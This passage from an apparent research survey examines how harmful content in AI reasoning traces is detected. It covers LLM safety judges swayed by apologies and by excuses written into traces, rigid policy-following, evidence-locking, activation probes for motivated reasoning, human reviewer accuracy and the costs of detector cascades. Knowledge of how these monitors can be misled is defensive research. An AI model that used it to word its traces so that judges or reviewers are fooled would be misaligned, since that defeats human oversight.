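That result is the most extreme of many comparisons. In the study's other safety dataset, the same judge became 2.4 points stricter on the same kind of reply under the same condition. Gupta and colleagues report that the share of replies labelled unsafe fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge and the consequence. But their detailed results for the two safety datasets average to a drop of only 0.3 to 2.6 points. The judges fairly consistently became more lenient, but the effect was small.

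More strikingly, the team claims that the bias leaves no sign in the judge's own reasoning. They searched 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1's traces for words and phrases connected with the consequences and found none. The search may not have worked as intended, because its terms included "production" and "consequence", which a judge could easily use for unrelated reasons when discussing a harmful reply. We would expect at least a few accidental matches in thousands of traces. Even if the search did work, a keyword search can miss a paraphrase. It is still plausible that a judge's explanation omits what influenced it, but this result is weak evidence for that.

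### Too pliable, too rigid or both?

If irrelevant wording can sway judges, we might expect relevant instructions to sway them even more. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found that they often don't. They tested 13 judges, mostly on users' requests, and varied either the background information or the definition of "unsafe". They measured how far a judge follows a new definition s′ in place of the original s by the share of its verdicts that change:

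steerability = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ | s′) ≠ f(xᵢ | s)]

Here f(xᵢ | s) is the verdict on request i under definition s, and the bracket counts 1 when the two verdicts differ.

Under one new definition, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content counted as unsafe. Under another, even neutral information about a risky subject counted as unsafe. On a set of 779 requests in four languages, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did. Leaving out the definition barely affected accuracy. A judge can therefore score well with a company's policy in its prompt while mostly applying the standard it learned in training.

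The judges could follow a strange definition when it didn't conflict with that standard. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most labelled every item correctly. They also followed the two altered definitions more than twice as well when the team replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed mentions of safety.

The results on background information are less damning. Explanations of new slang and recent events raised the average F1 by 6 points on requests written to need them, but gave no consistent benefit on the multilingual set. On that set, judges kept more than 70% of their verdicts after receiving more information. They may have been too rigid, or they may have already understood the requests and had no reason to change their verdicts. Irrelevant information had little effect on overall accuracy, as we would want.

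Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found much more flexible judges. They gave five models the same 200 agent transcripts with a strict policy and then a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, and of 516 changes, all but one went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. (Rewording a policy without changing its meaning also flipped some verdicts.)

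The verdicts changed in the right direction, but may not have changed by the right amount. The 200 transcripts came from a set in which half the items had different human labels under strict and lenient standards. If the same proportion held in the 200, and the two policies matched the human standards, about half the verdicts should have changed. Some judges would then have changed too few verdicts and others too many.

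Weng and colleagues kept the same categories of harm and changed how serious a violation had to be to count. Alloula and colleagues also reversed what counted as harm in some categories, which contradicts what models learn in training. Models may find it easier to adjust a threshold than to abandon a category of harm.

Judges can be easily swayed in some ways and rigid in others, possibly for the same reason. In training, models see many safe replies that apologise or refuse, so they learn to treat apologies and refusals as signs of safety. An apology before harmful text fits what the judge has learned, while an unusual definition conflicts with it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain the effect of apologies similarly. This doesn't explain everything, since safe replies also often cite sources, yet citing one made judges more suspicious. Nobody has yet tested the same judges on both problems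 with reasoning traces.

This matters whenever a company writes a policy for its own product. A judge that gives too much weight to the excuses in a trace and too little to the policy in its instructions makes both kinds of mistake, and its accuracy on standard tests may not reveal either one.

### Better instructions and different judges

The easiest remedy with good evidence is to rewrite the judge's instructions. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate on the most damaging text fell from 19.9% to 1.7% when it was given shorter instructions to ignore tone and framing and grade only actionable harmful content. The original instructions already included a warning to judge content instead of tone, so a warning isn't enough by itself. We don't know which difference between the two versions lowered the flip rate. Instructions about content also suit harmful information better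 than harmful conduct, because the reason for an action can change whether it breaks a rule.

Asking the same judge several times helps little. The text that flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts still flipped 18.2% when the majority of three verdicts was used. Combining different judges is more promising because they tend to fail on different cases. The same text flipped only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. A panel that flags a reply whenever any member does would be at least as hard to fool as its most robust member, but it would also include every member's false alarms.

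Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried panels of judges chosen to account for each judge's weaknesses. The panels agreed better with human labels and were less affected by irrelevant wording, but even the best panel remained sensitive to it.

A stronger judge may help, but size is a poor guide to strength here. In the test with identical replies, GPT-4 Turbo was more biased towards apologies than the smaller GPT-4o Mini, and Llama 3 70B was more biased than Llama 3 8B. The order of the two Llama models reversed in the more realistic test. These models are old, so newer ones may behave differently. A company would need to test a judge on the kinds of excuses its own models write before relying on it.

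### Evidence before the verdict

Another remedy is to make the judge collect its evidence before it decides. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this with five small open models that compared pairs of summaries. The judge first wrote notes on each summary, with supporting quotations. It could not change the notes afterwards, and it had to base its scores and verdict on them alone.

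In one experiment, judges gave verdicts on summaries with false labels for who or what had written them, then saw the same summaries with the correct labels. Judges that gave a verdict directly changed it 76% to 85% of the time. Judges with locked evidence changed it 5% to 22% of the time. Asking judges to reason through a list of criteria without locking the evidence hardly helped, and it made them more easily swayed by long-winded or confident writing than giving them no criteria.

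Part of the improvement may come from judges calling more ties. Most of these experiments used pairs of paraphrases with the same content, so a tie was usually the right answer. Without labels, judges with locked evidence called 82% to 94% of pairs a tie, while judges that answered directly almost never did. A safety judge that must choose between "safe" and "unsafe" cannot call a tie. The results also lack confidence intervals.

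For a reasoning trace, the judge could first quote each step that might break the policy, then compare the quotations with the policy without rereading the excuses. Nobody has measured how well this works. It depends on the judge quoting the right passages, and a quotation can mislead without its context. In the coding agent example, the edit breaks the rule, but the quoted edit wouldn't show whether the user had later given permission.

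### Hiding the trace

The most direct remedy is to have the small judge assess the answer both with and without the trace. If it finds a violation in the answer alone but approves the answer after reading the trace, the case goes to a stronger judge. This would escalate every case that Howe and Carroll counted, including those where the small judge was fully convinced. The small judge has to run a second time, but on a much shorter text. Some disagreements will be false alarms, because a trace can also contain a good reason for an answer that looks wrong. Howe and Carroll used the comparison to diagnose the problem and didn't measure how many false alarms it would cause.

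Hiding the trace completely would lose much more. In their experiments, the violation was always in the answer, as a harmful reply or the wrong recommendation, so a judge could catch it without the trace. But a judge that saw only the answer would miss harm that appears only in the reasoning, as in about a third of the unsafe traces in Yun and colleagues' main test.

Removing the reasoning would also deprive the judge of evidence about whether harmful conduct was intentional. A bad solution to a coding task may be a trick or an honest failure, and the model's reasoning is sometimes the only way to tell. The judge could still get some of that evidence from the agent's actions and tool results.

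A more selective approach would remove only the excuses and leave the harmful steps. But someone would first have to find the excuses, and the detectors in *HarmThoughts* often confused the roles that sentences play. Removing them would remove the good reasons along with the bad ones.

### Reading activations instead

A probe doesn't have to follow the argument in a trace. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to one of the answers. They compared each model's answers with and without the hint, and labelled its reasoning as motivated if it switched to the hinted answer, or as aligned with the hint if it would have chosen that answer anyway.

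They then trained probes on the model's activations to tell the two apart, and compared the probes with GPT-5 nano, which read the question, the hint and the full trace. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano for all three models, though only slightly for Llama. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano.

The comparison favours the probes. It used only traces that didn't mention the hint, where the text is least informative, and the judge was a small model. The probes were also trained on thousands of labelled examples of the same kinds of hint. Following a hint in a multiple-choice test differs greatly from excusing a harmful action, and nobody knows whether a probe trained on one would detect the other. Still, a probe's score could give a provider a reason to recheck a trace whose reasoning the judge has accepted.

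## How well people find harmful passages

A person often makes the final decision about a trace that a detector has flagged. People's accuracy is hard to measure because there is rarely a better reader to check them against. Most studies instead measure agreement, which is how often several people give the same text the same label.

### Measuring agreement

A simple percentage can be misleading, because two people who labelled at random would still agree some of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

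κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of label pairs within each item that match, averaged over all items. Pₑ is the share that would match by chance if people used each label as often as they do now but ignored the text. If pⱼ is the share of all labels that are type j, then Pₑ = Σ pⱼ².

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between people and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha allows partial disagreement, which is useful when people mark words instead of choosing a label. One measure of partial disagreement, MASI, calculates similarity by multiplying the overlap between two sets of words by a weight. The weight is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other and 1/3 if they only partly overlap. If one person marks two words and another marks those two and two more, the overlap is 2/4 and the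 weight is 2/3. The similarity is therefore 1/3 and the disagreement is 2/3.

People agree fairly well when they label reasoning traces. Kappa was 0.75 for labels on whole traces in ReasoningShield's test set. For *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar and colleagues had two groups of four people label the sentences of 13 traces, and kappa was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other.

Two studies of other material found lower agreement on some tasks. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), people looked for mistakes in failed agent runs. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025), students marked the toxic words in online comments.

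| Task | Study | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a whole reasoning trace | ReasoningShield | Kappa | 0.75 |
| Give each sentence of a trace one of 16 labels | *HarmThoughts* | Kappa | 0.74 and 0.80 |
| Find every mistaken step in an agent run | *TRAJDEBUG* | Kappa | 0.54 |
| Say whether each mistake was repaired, persisted or had no effect | *TRAJDEBUG* | Kappa | 0.38 |
| Name the mistake that caused the failure, customer-service runs | *TRAJDEBUG* | Kappa | 0.91 |
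| Name the mistake that caused the failure, software runs | *TRAJDEBUG* | Kappa | 0.67 |
| Mark the toxic words in a comment | *TRuST* | Alpha | 0.55 |

### Why the figures aren't comparable

Kappa depends on how many labels there are and how often people use each one, so the table doesn't show that people are better at labelling sentences in traces than at finding toxic words. In Qi and colleagues' software runs, pairs of annotators named the same decisive mistake 66.7% of the time. The runs averaged about 120 steps, so chance agreement was close to zero and kappa was 0.67. In the customer-service runs, annotators also had to say what kind of information the mistake contradicted. They agreed slightly more often, 68.9% of the time, but nearly all the mistakes fell into two categories, so chance agreement was about 47% and kappa was only 0.41.

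Rare labels also lower kappa. Suppose two people label the same 1,000 sentences and disagree about 20, so they agree on 98%. If each calls half the sentences harmful, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.96. If each calls only 20 sentences harmful, chance agreement is 96% and kappa is 0.49. Most sentences in *HarmThoughts* are harmful, so the same annotators might get a much lower kappa on ordinary traces, even if they disagreed no more often.

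Kakkar and colleagues tested 12 candidate annotators on telling similar labels apart and kept the eight who scored above 60%. The team had also developed its labels by reading 691 sentences from 13 traces, apparently the same ones the annotators went on to label. New reviewers working on new traces would probably agree less.

Some agreement figures leave out the hardest cases. Qi and colleagues started with 110 software runs but dropped the 24 on which no two annotators named the same mistake. Including those runs would lower pairwise agreement from 67% to about 52%. The published figures imply that all three annotators agreed on only about 43 of the 110 runs.

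In *TRuST*, the marked passages had a median length of one word, and many were common insults. Agreement on the marked passages was still only 0.55, about the same as the 0.56 for whether a comment was toxic. A harmful passage in a reasoning trace can run to several sentences, so readers can also disagree about where it starts and ends.

### Agreement isn't recall

Two readers can agree perfectly and still miss harmful passages, because a passage they both miss counts as agreement. If a trace has 20 harmful sentences and both readers flag only the same ten obvious ones, kappa is 1 but recall is 50%.

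It is possible to estimate recall from the overlap between two readers, using a formula that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one reader correctly flags a passages, another correctly flags b, and m of these are the same. If their misses are independent, the total number of harmful passages is about

N = ab / m

With 20 correct flags each and ten in common, N is 40, so each reader found about half.

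Misses usually aren't independent, because some passages are hard for everyone. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites evidence that when one person misses a target in an image, a second person tends to miss it too. The two readers' finds then overlap more than they would by chance, so the formula underestimates the total and makes both readers look better than they are.

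The rule for combining labels can also leave out real mistakes. When Qi and colleagues had three students look for every mistake in 50 agent runs, a step counted as mistaken only if all three marked it and cited evidence. This keeps out doubtful cases, but if each student independently caught 80% of the real mistakes, all three would catch only 51% of them. If a detector found the others, they would be counted as false alarms.

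People can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions about DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B traces on simple school mathematics. Each question highlighted one sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences the model had depended on to write it. To find the right answer, the team deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the highlighted sentence again. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the model had depended on the deleted one.

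People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Spending longer on a question didn't help. On half the questions, at least half the people chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

The test may be harder than it looks, because deleting a sentence can change the order in which a model does things without changing its argument. In one example, the highlighted sentence gives the length of a sprint. The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and the sentence that states the distance is a wrong answer. So these results are more relevant to harmful conduct, where a reviewer may need to work out from the trace why the model did something. They don't show that people would overlook explicit dangerous instructions.

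### How long reading takes

The best figures on reading time come from *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), in which four people hired for their experience in software engineering and debugging annotated 148 agent traces. Annotating a trace took them about 30 minutes for web research and 40 minutes for software repair. Four rounds of checking, at about 20 minutes each, raised the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes per trace.

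Even these times are short for the amount of text. The raw software traces averaged about 617,000 tokens, or roughly 460,000 words. At a typical speed of about 240 words per minute, a person can read 9,600 words in 40 minutes, about 2% of the total. Much of a raw log is probably formatting and repeated text that a person can skip, but the annotators still had to decide what to read closely. Reading a 20,000-word reasoning trace once would take over 80 minutes at the same speed, so reviewer fatigue could soon limit how many traces a provider can escalate.

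Reviewers revised 5.6% of the 444 steps they checked in software traces and 5.3% of the 697 they checked in research traces, which Deshpande and colleagues interpret as high agreement. But most steps in the software traces had no error. If the checked traces were typical, about 84 of the 444 steps contained one, and 25 revisions is a lot if most of them concerned those 84 steps. Reviewers were also checking existing annotations, which makes agreement easier than annotating the steps from scratch.

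### What makes traces hard to read

Long traces are tiring partly because of how models write them. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to find the errors in a trace and explain their causes. Several said the trace was too long and repetitive and had no summary. Four had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or went back to an earlier idea.

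They also looked in different places. One first checked whether the model's plan was reasonable, another focused on key assumptions and results, and a third looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. These methods are sensible for finding a mistake in an argument, but they could easily miss a harmful sentence in a part of the trace that seems to be going well. Nine people and one example are too few to show how common each problem is.

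The team then built a tool, ReasonDiag, that draws a trace as a diagram. A reader can click back from a step to its premises or forward to the steps that depend on it. This could help with harmful passages too, because a reviewer often needs distant text to decide whether a step broke a rule. The tool also flags possible errors, deliberately including factual claims for which it finds no evidence either way. Interviews with 16 people suggested that it made traces easier to understand and errors easier to find, but people can like a tool that makes them less accurate. Because ReasonDiag flags so many claims, it also depends on users to reject its false alarms.

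### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In some experiments, miss rates rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% just because targets became rarer. The evidence comes from visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, tumours in medical scans or a particular letter among others.

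There are two possible explanations. People might get worse at telling targets from other things, or they might demand more evidence before saying that a target is present. Researchers separate the two by using the hit rate H, which is the same as recall, and the false positive rate F:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. A higher d′ means a person distinguishes targets better, and a higher c means they are more reluctant to report a target.

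Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2.5. With a criterion of 0, they miss 11% of harmful traces and wrongly flag 11% of harmless ones. If the criterion rises to 0.8, they miss 33% and wrongly flag 2%. They can still tell harmful traces from harmless ones as well as before, but they miss three times as many harmful traces.

This shift can be reasonable. If ten traces in 1,000 are harmful, the higher criterion adds about two misses but prevents about 85 false alarms. It is a problem only if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as it may when the passage contains instructions for a weapon.

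*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between searches where 40% to 60% of the images contained a target and searches where at most 30% did, usually 2% to 5%. When targets were rarer, the criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while sensitivity didn't change reliably. Results didn't differ reliably between novices and professionals.

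The real effect is probably smaller. The largest shifts tended to come from small studies, which can be a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because the feedback constantly reminded them that most images had no target. Most content reviewers don't find out right after each decision whether it was correct, so laboratory studies may exaggerate how much reviewers would miss.

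Without feedback, people can instead start to include more borderline items in a category as it becomes rarer, as happened in some experiments where they sorted items one at a time. Reviewing a trace involves both searching and sorting, so a reviewer might overlook a harmful passage because such passages are rare, or start to call mild passages harmful because they haven't seen a serious one for days.

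These findings come from images, so they are only indirect evidence about text. A person can see a whole image at once and choose where to look, whereas a reader normally goes through a text in order and has to understand it. A direct test would give the same reviewers two sets of the same kind of traces, the first with harmful passages in half of them and the second with harmful passages in one in a hundred, and compare the rates of misses and false alarms between the sets.

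### Inserting practice targets

If people miss targets because they expect few of them, adding some known ones might help. Airport software already adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards, mainly for training and to monitor performance.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether adding displays that contain a target helps people find rare targets. Participants looked for a T among L shapes, and in later experiments also for an O among Qs. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The practice condition added 50 displays that all contained a target, usually with feedback. The hit rate on ordinary displays rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in the third experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in the fourth, with almost no false alarms.

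The benefit depended on practising the right target. When all the practice displays contained one letter, people didn't get better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because they learned to look first at shapes that resembled the letter they had practised most. They didn't inspect more shapes with practice. For trace review, this suggests that planting examples of cybercrime might make reviewers better at finding cybercrime without making them better at finding instructions for making a poison.

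Chen and Howe's results were less encouraging. They compared two ways of using the same amount of effort to search simulated breast scans. In one, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements, as in Australian breast screening. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved went to searching extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

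With the more realistic simulated tumours, the extra images raised both the hit rate and the false positive rate. Sensitivity was about the same as with two readers, so Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Only 13 or 14 people did the initial searches in their experiments, which could have been too few to detect a modest difference.

The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Becker and colleagues compared practice targets with no practice targets, while Chen and Howe compared practice targets with a second reader. False alarms were so rare in Becker and colleagues' experiments that they couldn't calculate sensitivity in the usual way. On a harder task such as reading traces, practice targets might only make reviewers flag more passages, whether harmful or not.

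Because the organisation knows where the planted passages are, it can also use them to measure its reviewers' recall directly instead of inferring it from agreement between reviewers. The more the planted passages differ from real ones, the less accurate this measurement would be.

### Highlighting suspicious text

A language model can also help reviewers by showing them where to look. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot with Google's own content reviewers on a real review queue covering more than 20 policies. When a model highlighted the relevant passages, reviewers' precision and recall both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. Simply flagging more would normally raise recall and lower precision, so the reviewers' decisions became more accurate overall.

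In the same pilot, Google used a model to remove clearly harmless items before anyone read them. The model kept 95.1% of the violating content and removed 41.5% of the queue, so the share of violating items in the queue rose by a factor of about 1.6. If the low-prevalence effect applies to text, a filter like this might reduce it a little, but nobody would read the 4.9% of violating items that the model removed.

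These results are direct evidence about moderating text, but much of what Google's reviewers read is shorter than a reasoning trace, such as the online comments in the team's main dataset. Highlights could help more in a long trace, where finding the passage takes most of the time. They could also do more damage there, because a reviewer with 20,000 words to read has a strong reason to skip whatever the model didn't highlight.

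### When reviewers trust the tool too much

Thomas and colleagues warn that help from a model may bias reviewers towards agreeing with it. Psychologists distinguish automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to signs that it isn't, from the related confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

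*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who were checking answers from GPT-4 and knew that it was usually but not always right. In one experiment, people became more confident in long answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Some also had research guidance from GPT-4, but it gave no overall advantage.

In the other experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, which got 75% of them right on its own. Half the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on questions that GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall. A reviewer could read the best arguments for calling a passage harmful and for calling it safe. That might help with reasoning traces, which often contain only the model's arguments for what it did.

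The people in these experiments were checking facts rather than looking for harm, and their questions were deliberately outside their expertise. A trained reviewer who knows the policy well may rely less on the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study with more encouraging results and concluded that its participants had probably done well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked.

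Model suggestions can also affect the labels that researchers treat as correct. Qi and colleagues' annotators saw suggestions from three language models before naming the decisive mistake in each run. In the customer-service runs, the final human label matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's suggestion 77% of the time. This could mean that the suggestions were often right or that they swayed the annotators. All the annotators saw the same suggestions, which may also explain some of their very high agreement with each other on those runs.

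### Do highlights guide readers or narrow their attention?

An average improvement can hide a loss. Suppose a tool highlights a share h of the harmful passages. If reviewers catch a share r₁ of the highlighted passages and a share r₂ of the others, their total recall is

R = h·r₁ + (1 − h)·r₂

Suppose reviewers catch 70% of harmful passages without help. With a tool that highlights 80% of the harmful passages, they catch 90% of the highlighted ones. If they also start to skim the remaining text and catch only 40% of the harmful passages the tool misses, their total recall is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%. Total recall rises by ten percentage points, about as much as in Google's result, but reviewers become much worse at finding the passages the tool misses.

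Google's headline figures combine highlighted and unhighlighted content, so they can't show whether highlighting made people miss more of the unhighlighted content. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, practising searching for one letter drew people's eyes towards similar shapes but didn't significantly reduce their success at finding the letter they hadn't practised. This is slightly reassuring, but the evidence is indirect because highlights, unlike practice, show people where to look in a particular display.

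To find out, an organisation could plant harmful passages, highlight only some of them, and compare reviewers' recall on the unhighlighted ones with their recall when nothing is highlighted. It could also have reviewers read the trace and record a verdict before the highlights appear. Recchia and colleagues mention earlier proposals to delay a system's prediction in this way. Reviewers would then have to go back to the trace, which would lose some of the time that highlights might save.

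## What detection costs, and how detectors are combined

A person needs over 80 minutes to read a 20,000-word trace, while a small language model can process it for less than a cent. Companies therefore run cheap detectors on every trace and have people review only the few cases that remain. How well this works depends on how much each detector costs and whether the detectors make the same mistakes.

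### The price of one reading

The table shows what it costs to read a 20,000-word trace (about 27,000 tokens) once and write a 300-token verdict. The prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Pricing*, as listed between September and November 2026. The $30 hourly cost of a reviewer is an assumption.

| Detector | Cost per trace |
|---|---|
| Probe on a model that is already running | Almost nothing |
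| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.003 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.006 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.11 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.29 |
| Person, at $30 an hour | $42 |

Agent transcripts cost much more to read. One reading of 600,000 tokens costs about $4.80 with Fable 5.2 and $0.30 with Haiku 5.5, whose price per token is five times as high when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. Splitting the transcript into pieces below that limit can reduce dilution and also lowers Haiku's cost to about $0.06. A person would need about 31 hours to read the same transcript.

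A probe needs little extra computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate four-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as LLM judges. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) puts the ratio at about a million for judges of similar accuracy. The saving disappears for anyone who has only a saved transcript, because they would have to run the whole model over it to get the activations.

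Guard models that companies run themselves have no list price, but we can estimate the extra computing they need. Computing per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so an eight-billion-parameter guard that reads everything a 70-billion-parameter model reads and writes adds about 11% to the larger model's computing. OpenAI's moderation model is free to use, but it was one of the weak tools in ReasoningShield's pilot.

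### What HarmThoughts paid

Kakkar and colleagues paid $22.38 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label the 1,018 traces in *HarmThoughts*, or about 2.2 cents per trace. The labeling used 33.8 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens. Morph's *Anthropic API Pricing* (2026) lists Sonnet 4.6 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, the labeling would cost about $106, and Anthropic's 50% discount for batch processing would lower that only to $53.

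The likeliest explanation is prompt caching. The provider stores the start of a prompt and charges less when a later request begins with the same text, usually a tenth of the normal input price. The team cached its instructions and labelled examples, which were the same for every trace. If 92% of the input tokens came from the cache, the bill would be

33.8 × (0.08 × $3 + 0.92 × $0.30) + 0.3 × $15 ≈ $22

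That share is plausible. It implies that each request contained about 30,000 tokens of instructions and examples and just under 3,000 tokens of other text, which is about right for traces averaging 56 sentences. A batch discount with less caching would also fit, but the paper mentions only caching.

Two cents is therefore a reasonable estimate for a short trace with heavily reused instructions. The text of a 20,000-word trace alone would cost about 8 cents at the same rates, because caching saves nothing on text the provider is processing for the first time.

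### Why rereading gets expensive

The bill also indicates that the team labelled all the sentences in a trace with a single request, as the paper's appendix describes. It works out at only 593 input tokens per sentence, far too few for a request containing the instructions and the whole trace. The main text instead describes giving Claude the whole trace with one sentence highlighted, which suggests a separate request for each sentence.

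The difference matters because the cost of rereading grows with the square of the length. Suppose a trace has n sentences of s tokens each. Reading it once takes ns tokens. Rereading all of it for every sentence takes

n × ns = n²s

so a trace ten times as long costs 100 times as much. With 1,000 sentences of 27 tokens, one reading takes 27,000 tokens and rereading takes 27 million. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, the input cost rises from 5 cents to $54. Caching would reduce the $54 to about $3, but the cost would still grow with the square of the length. For *HarmThoughts*, one request per sentence would have used about 1.9 billion input tokens and cost over $550, even if every token had come from the cache.

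Checking a transcript repeatedly as it grows helped the judges in *Classifier Context Rot*, but it has a milder version of this problem. With k evenly spaced checks, the judge reads the equivalent of (k + 1)/2 full transcripts, or 5.5 for ten checks. If the checks come every 10,000 tokens, their number grows with the transcript, so the total amount of text the judge reads again grows with the square of the transcript's length.

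Judging chunks separately avoids this growth, but the judge has to reread its instructions for each chunk. A 20,000-word trace splits into 157 chunks of up to 128 words. If the instructions are 1,000 tokens long, the judge reads about 184,000 tokens in total, nearly seven times as many as in a single reading of the whole trace. Shortening or caching the instructions can therefore save much of this computation.

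### Delay, and guards that reason first

The acceptable delay depends on what the detector is for. A company auditing last week's transcripts can use batch processing, which takes up to 24 hours according to Morph. A streaming detector has seconds at most to respond, and writing out its reasoning can easily take that long.

Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *PSRT*, found that such guards typically generated 220 to 260 tokens per verdict on plain harmful requests, and over 800 on some more elaborate requests. At 100 tokens per second, 240 tokens would take 2.4 seconds. The team then replaced the reasoning with a fixed block of learned values, so that the guard could give its verdict immediately. Average F1 across seven models fell by only 1.5 points.

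*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found even less benefit from reasoning. A one-billion-parameter Llama model had an F1 of 81.4% whether it was trained to write its reasoning before the verdict or to give the verdict alone, with the same examples used for both. LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter classifier that writes no reasoning, scored 82.9% and needed about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guard.

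The gap was larger at a strict false positive limit. With at most 1% of harmless items flagged, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful ones and a reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Na attributes this to reasoning guards assigning near-certain probabilities to every verdict, which leaves few intermediate scores for setting a threshold. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) also found that reasoning can improve accuracy while lowering recall at strict false positive limits. But LeanGuard and the reasoning guard have different designs, so Na's comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from reasoning.

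Na also argues that the guard makes its decision before it starts to reason. When the guard reasoned again about the same input, the majority verdict changed only about 5% of the time. This is weak evidence, because a guard that reasoned its way to the right answer every time would be just as consistent. A probe on the guard's activations provides better evidence, because it gave about the same probability of harm early in the reasoning as at the verdict.

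These results may not apply to long traces. Na's tests used standard moderation datasets, on which LeanGuard did well with only 512 tokens of input. On reasoning traces, one of ReasoningShield's labelling models was 22 points less accurate without its analysis steps. More reasoning also usually helped the judges that read very long coding transcripts.

The extra cost of reasoning is also proportionally much smaller on a long trace. With Sonnet 5.5, 300 tokens of reasoning cost 0.3 cents, which is 15 times the cost of reading a 100-token request but only about 6% of the cost of reading a 27,000-token trace. Reasoning once per trace therefore seems worth paying for when there is time. Reasoning about each of 157 chunks would cost about 47 cents, which is more than any model in the table costs to read the trace once.

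### Passing suspicious cases upward

Sending only some cases to a more expensive detector is called staged review, or a cascade. If the cheap detector costs c₁ per transcript, the expensive one costs c₂, and the share sent upward is e, the average cost is

c₁ + e·c₂

In Anthropic's first cascade for detecting weapons-related content, Cunningham and colleagues used a first-stage classifier that needed about a third as much compute as the second-stage one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and most of that went to the first stage. They then replaced the first classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, which brings the average close to 5.5%.

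| System | Computing, relative to the oldest system (%) | Real queries refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073 |
| One classifier that reads answers in context | 150 | 0.038 |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then an expensive classifier | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The original version of the oldest system added 23% to the computing needed to run the model. If that figure still applied, the newest system would add less than 1%. Staging accounts for only part of the reduction. The first cascade used 5.4 times less computing than the single classifier, but a newer, more efficient classifier for the compute-heavy stage would have achieved a threefold reduction by itself.

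A cheap detector can decide the clear cases itself and send only the uncertain ones to a more expensive model. Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. It accepted prompts that scored below the lower one, flagged those above the higher one, and sent the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually raised the error, because Flash began to reverse the probe's correct classifications. The error bars were wide, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

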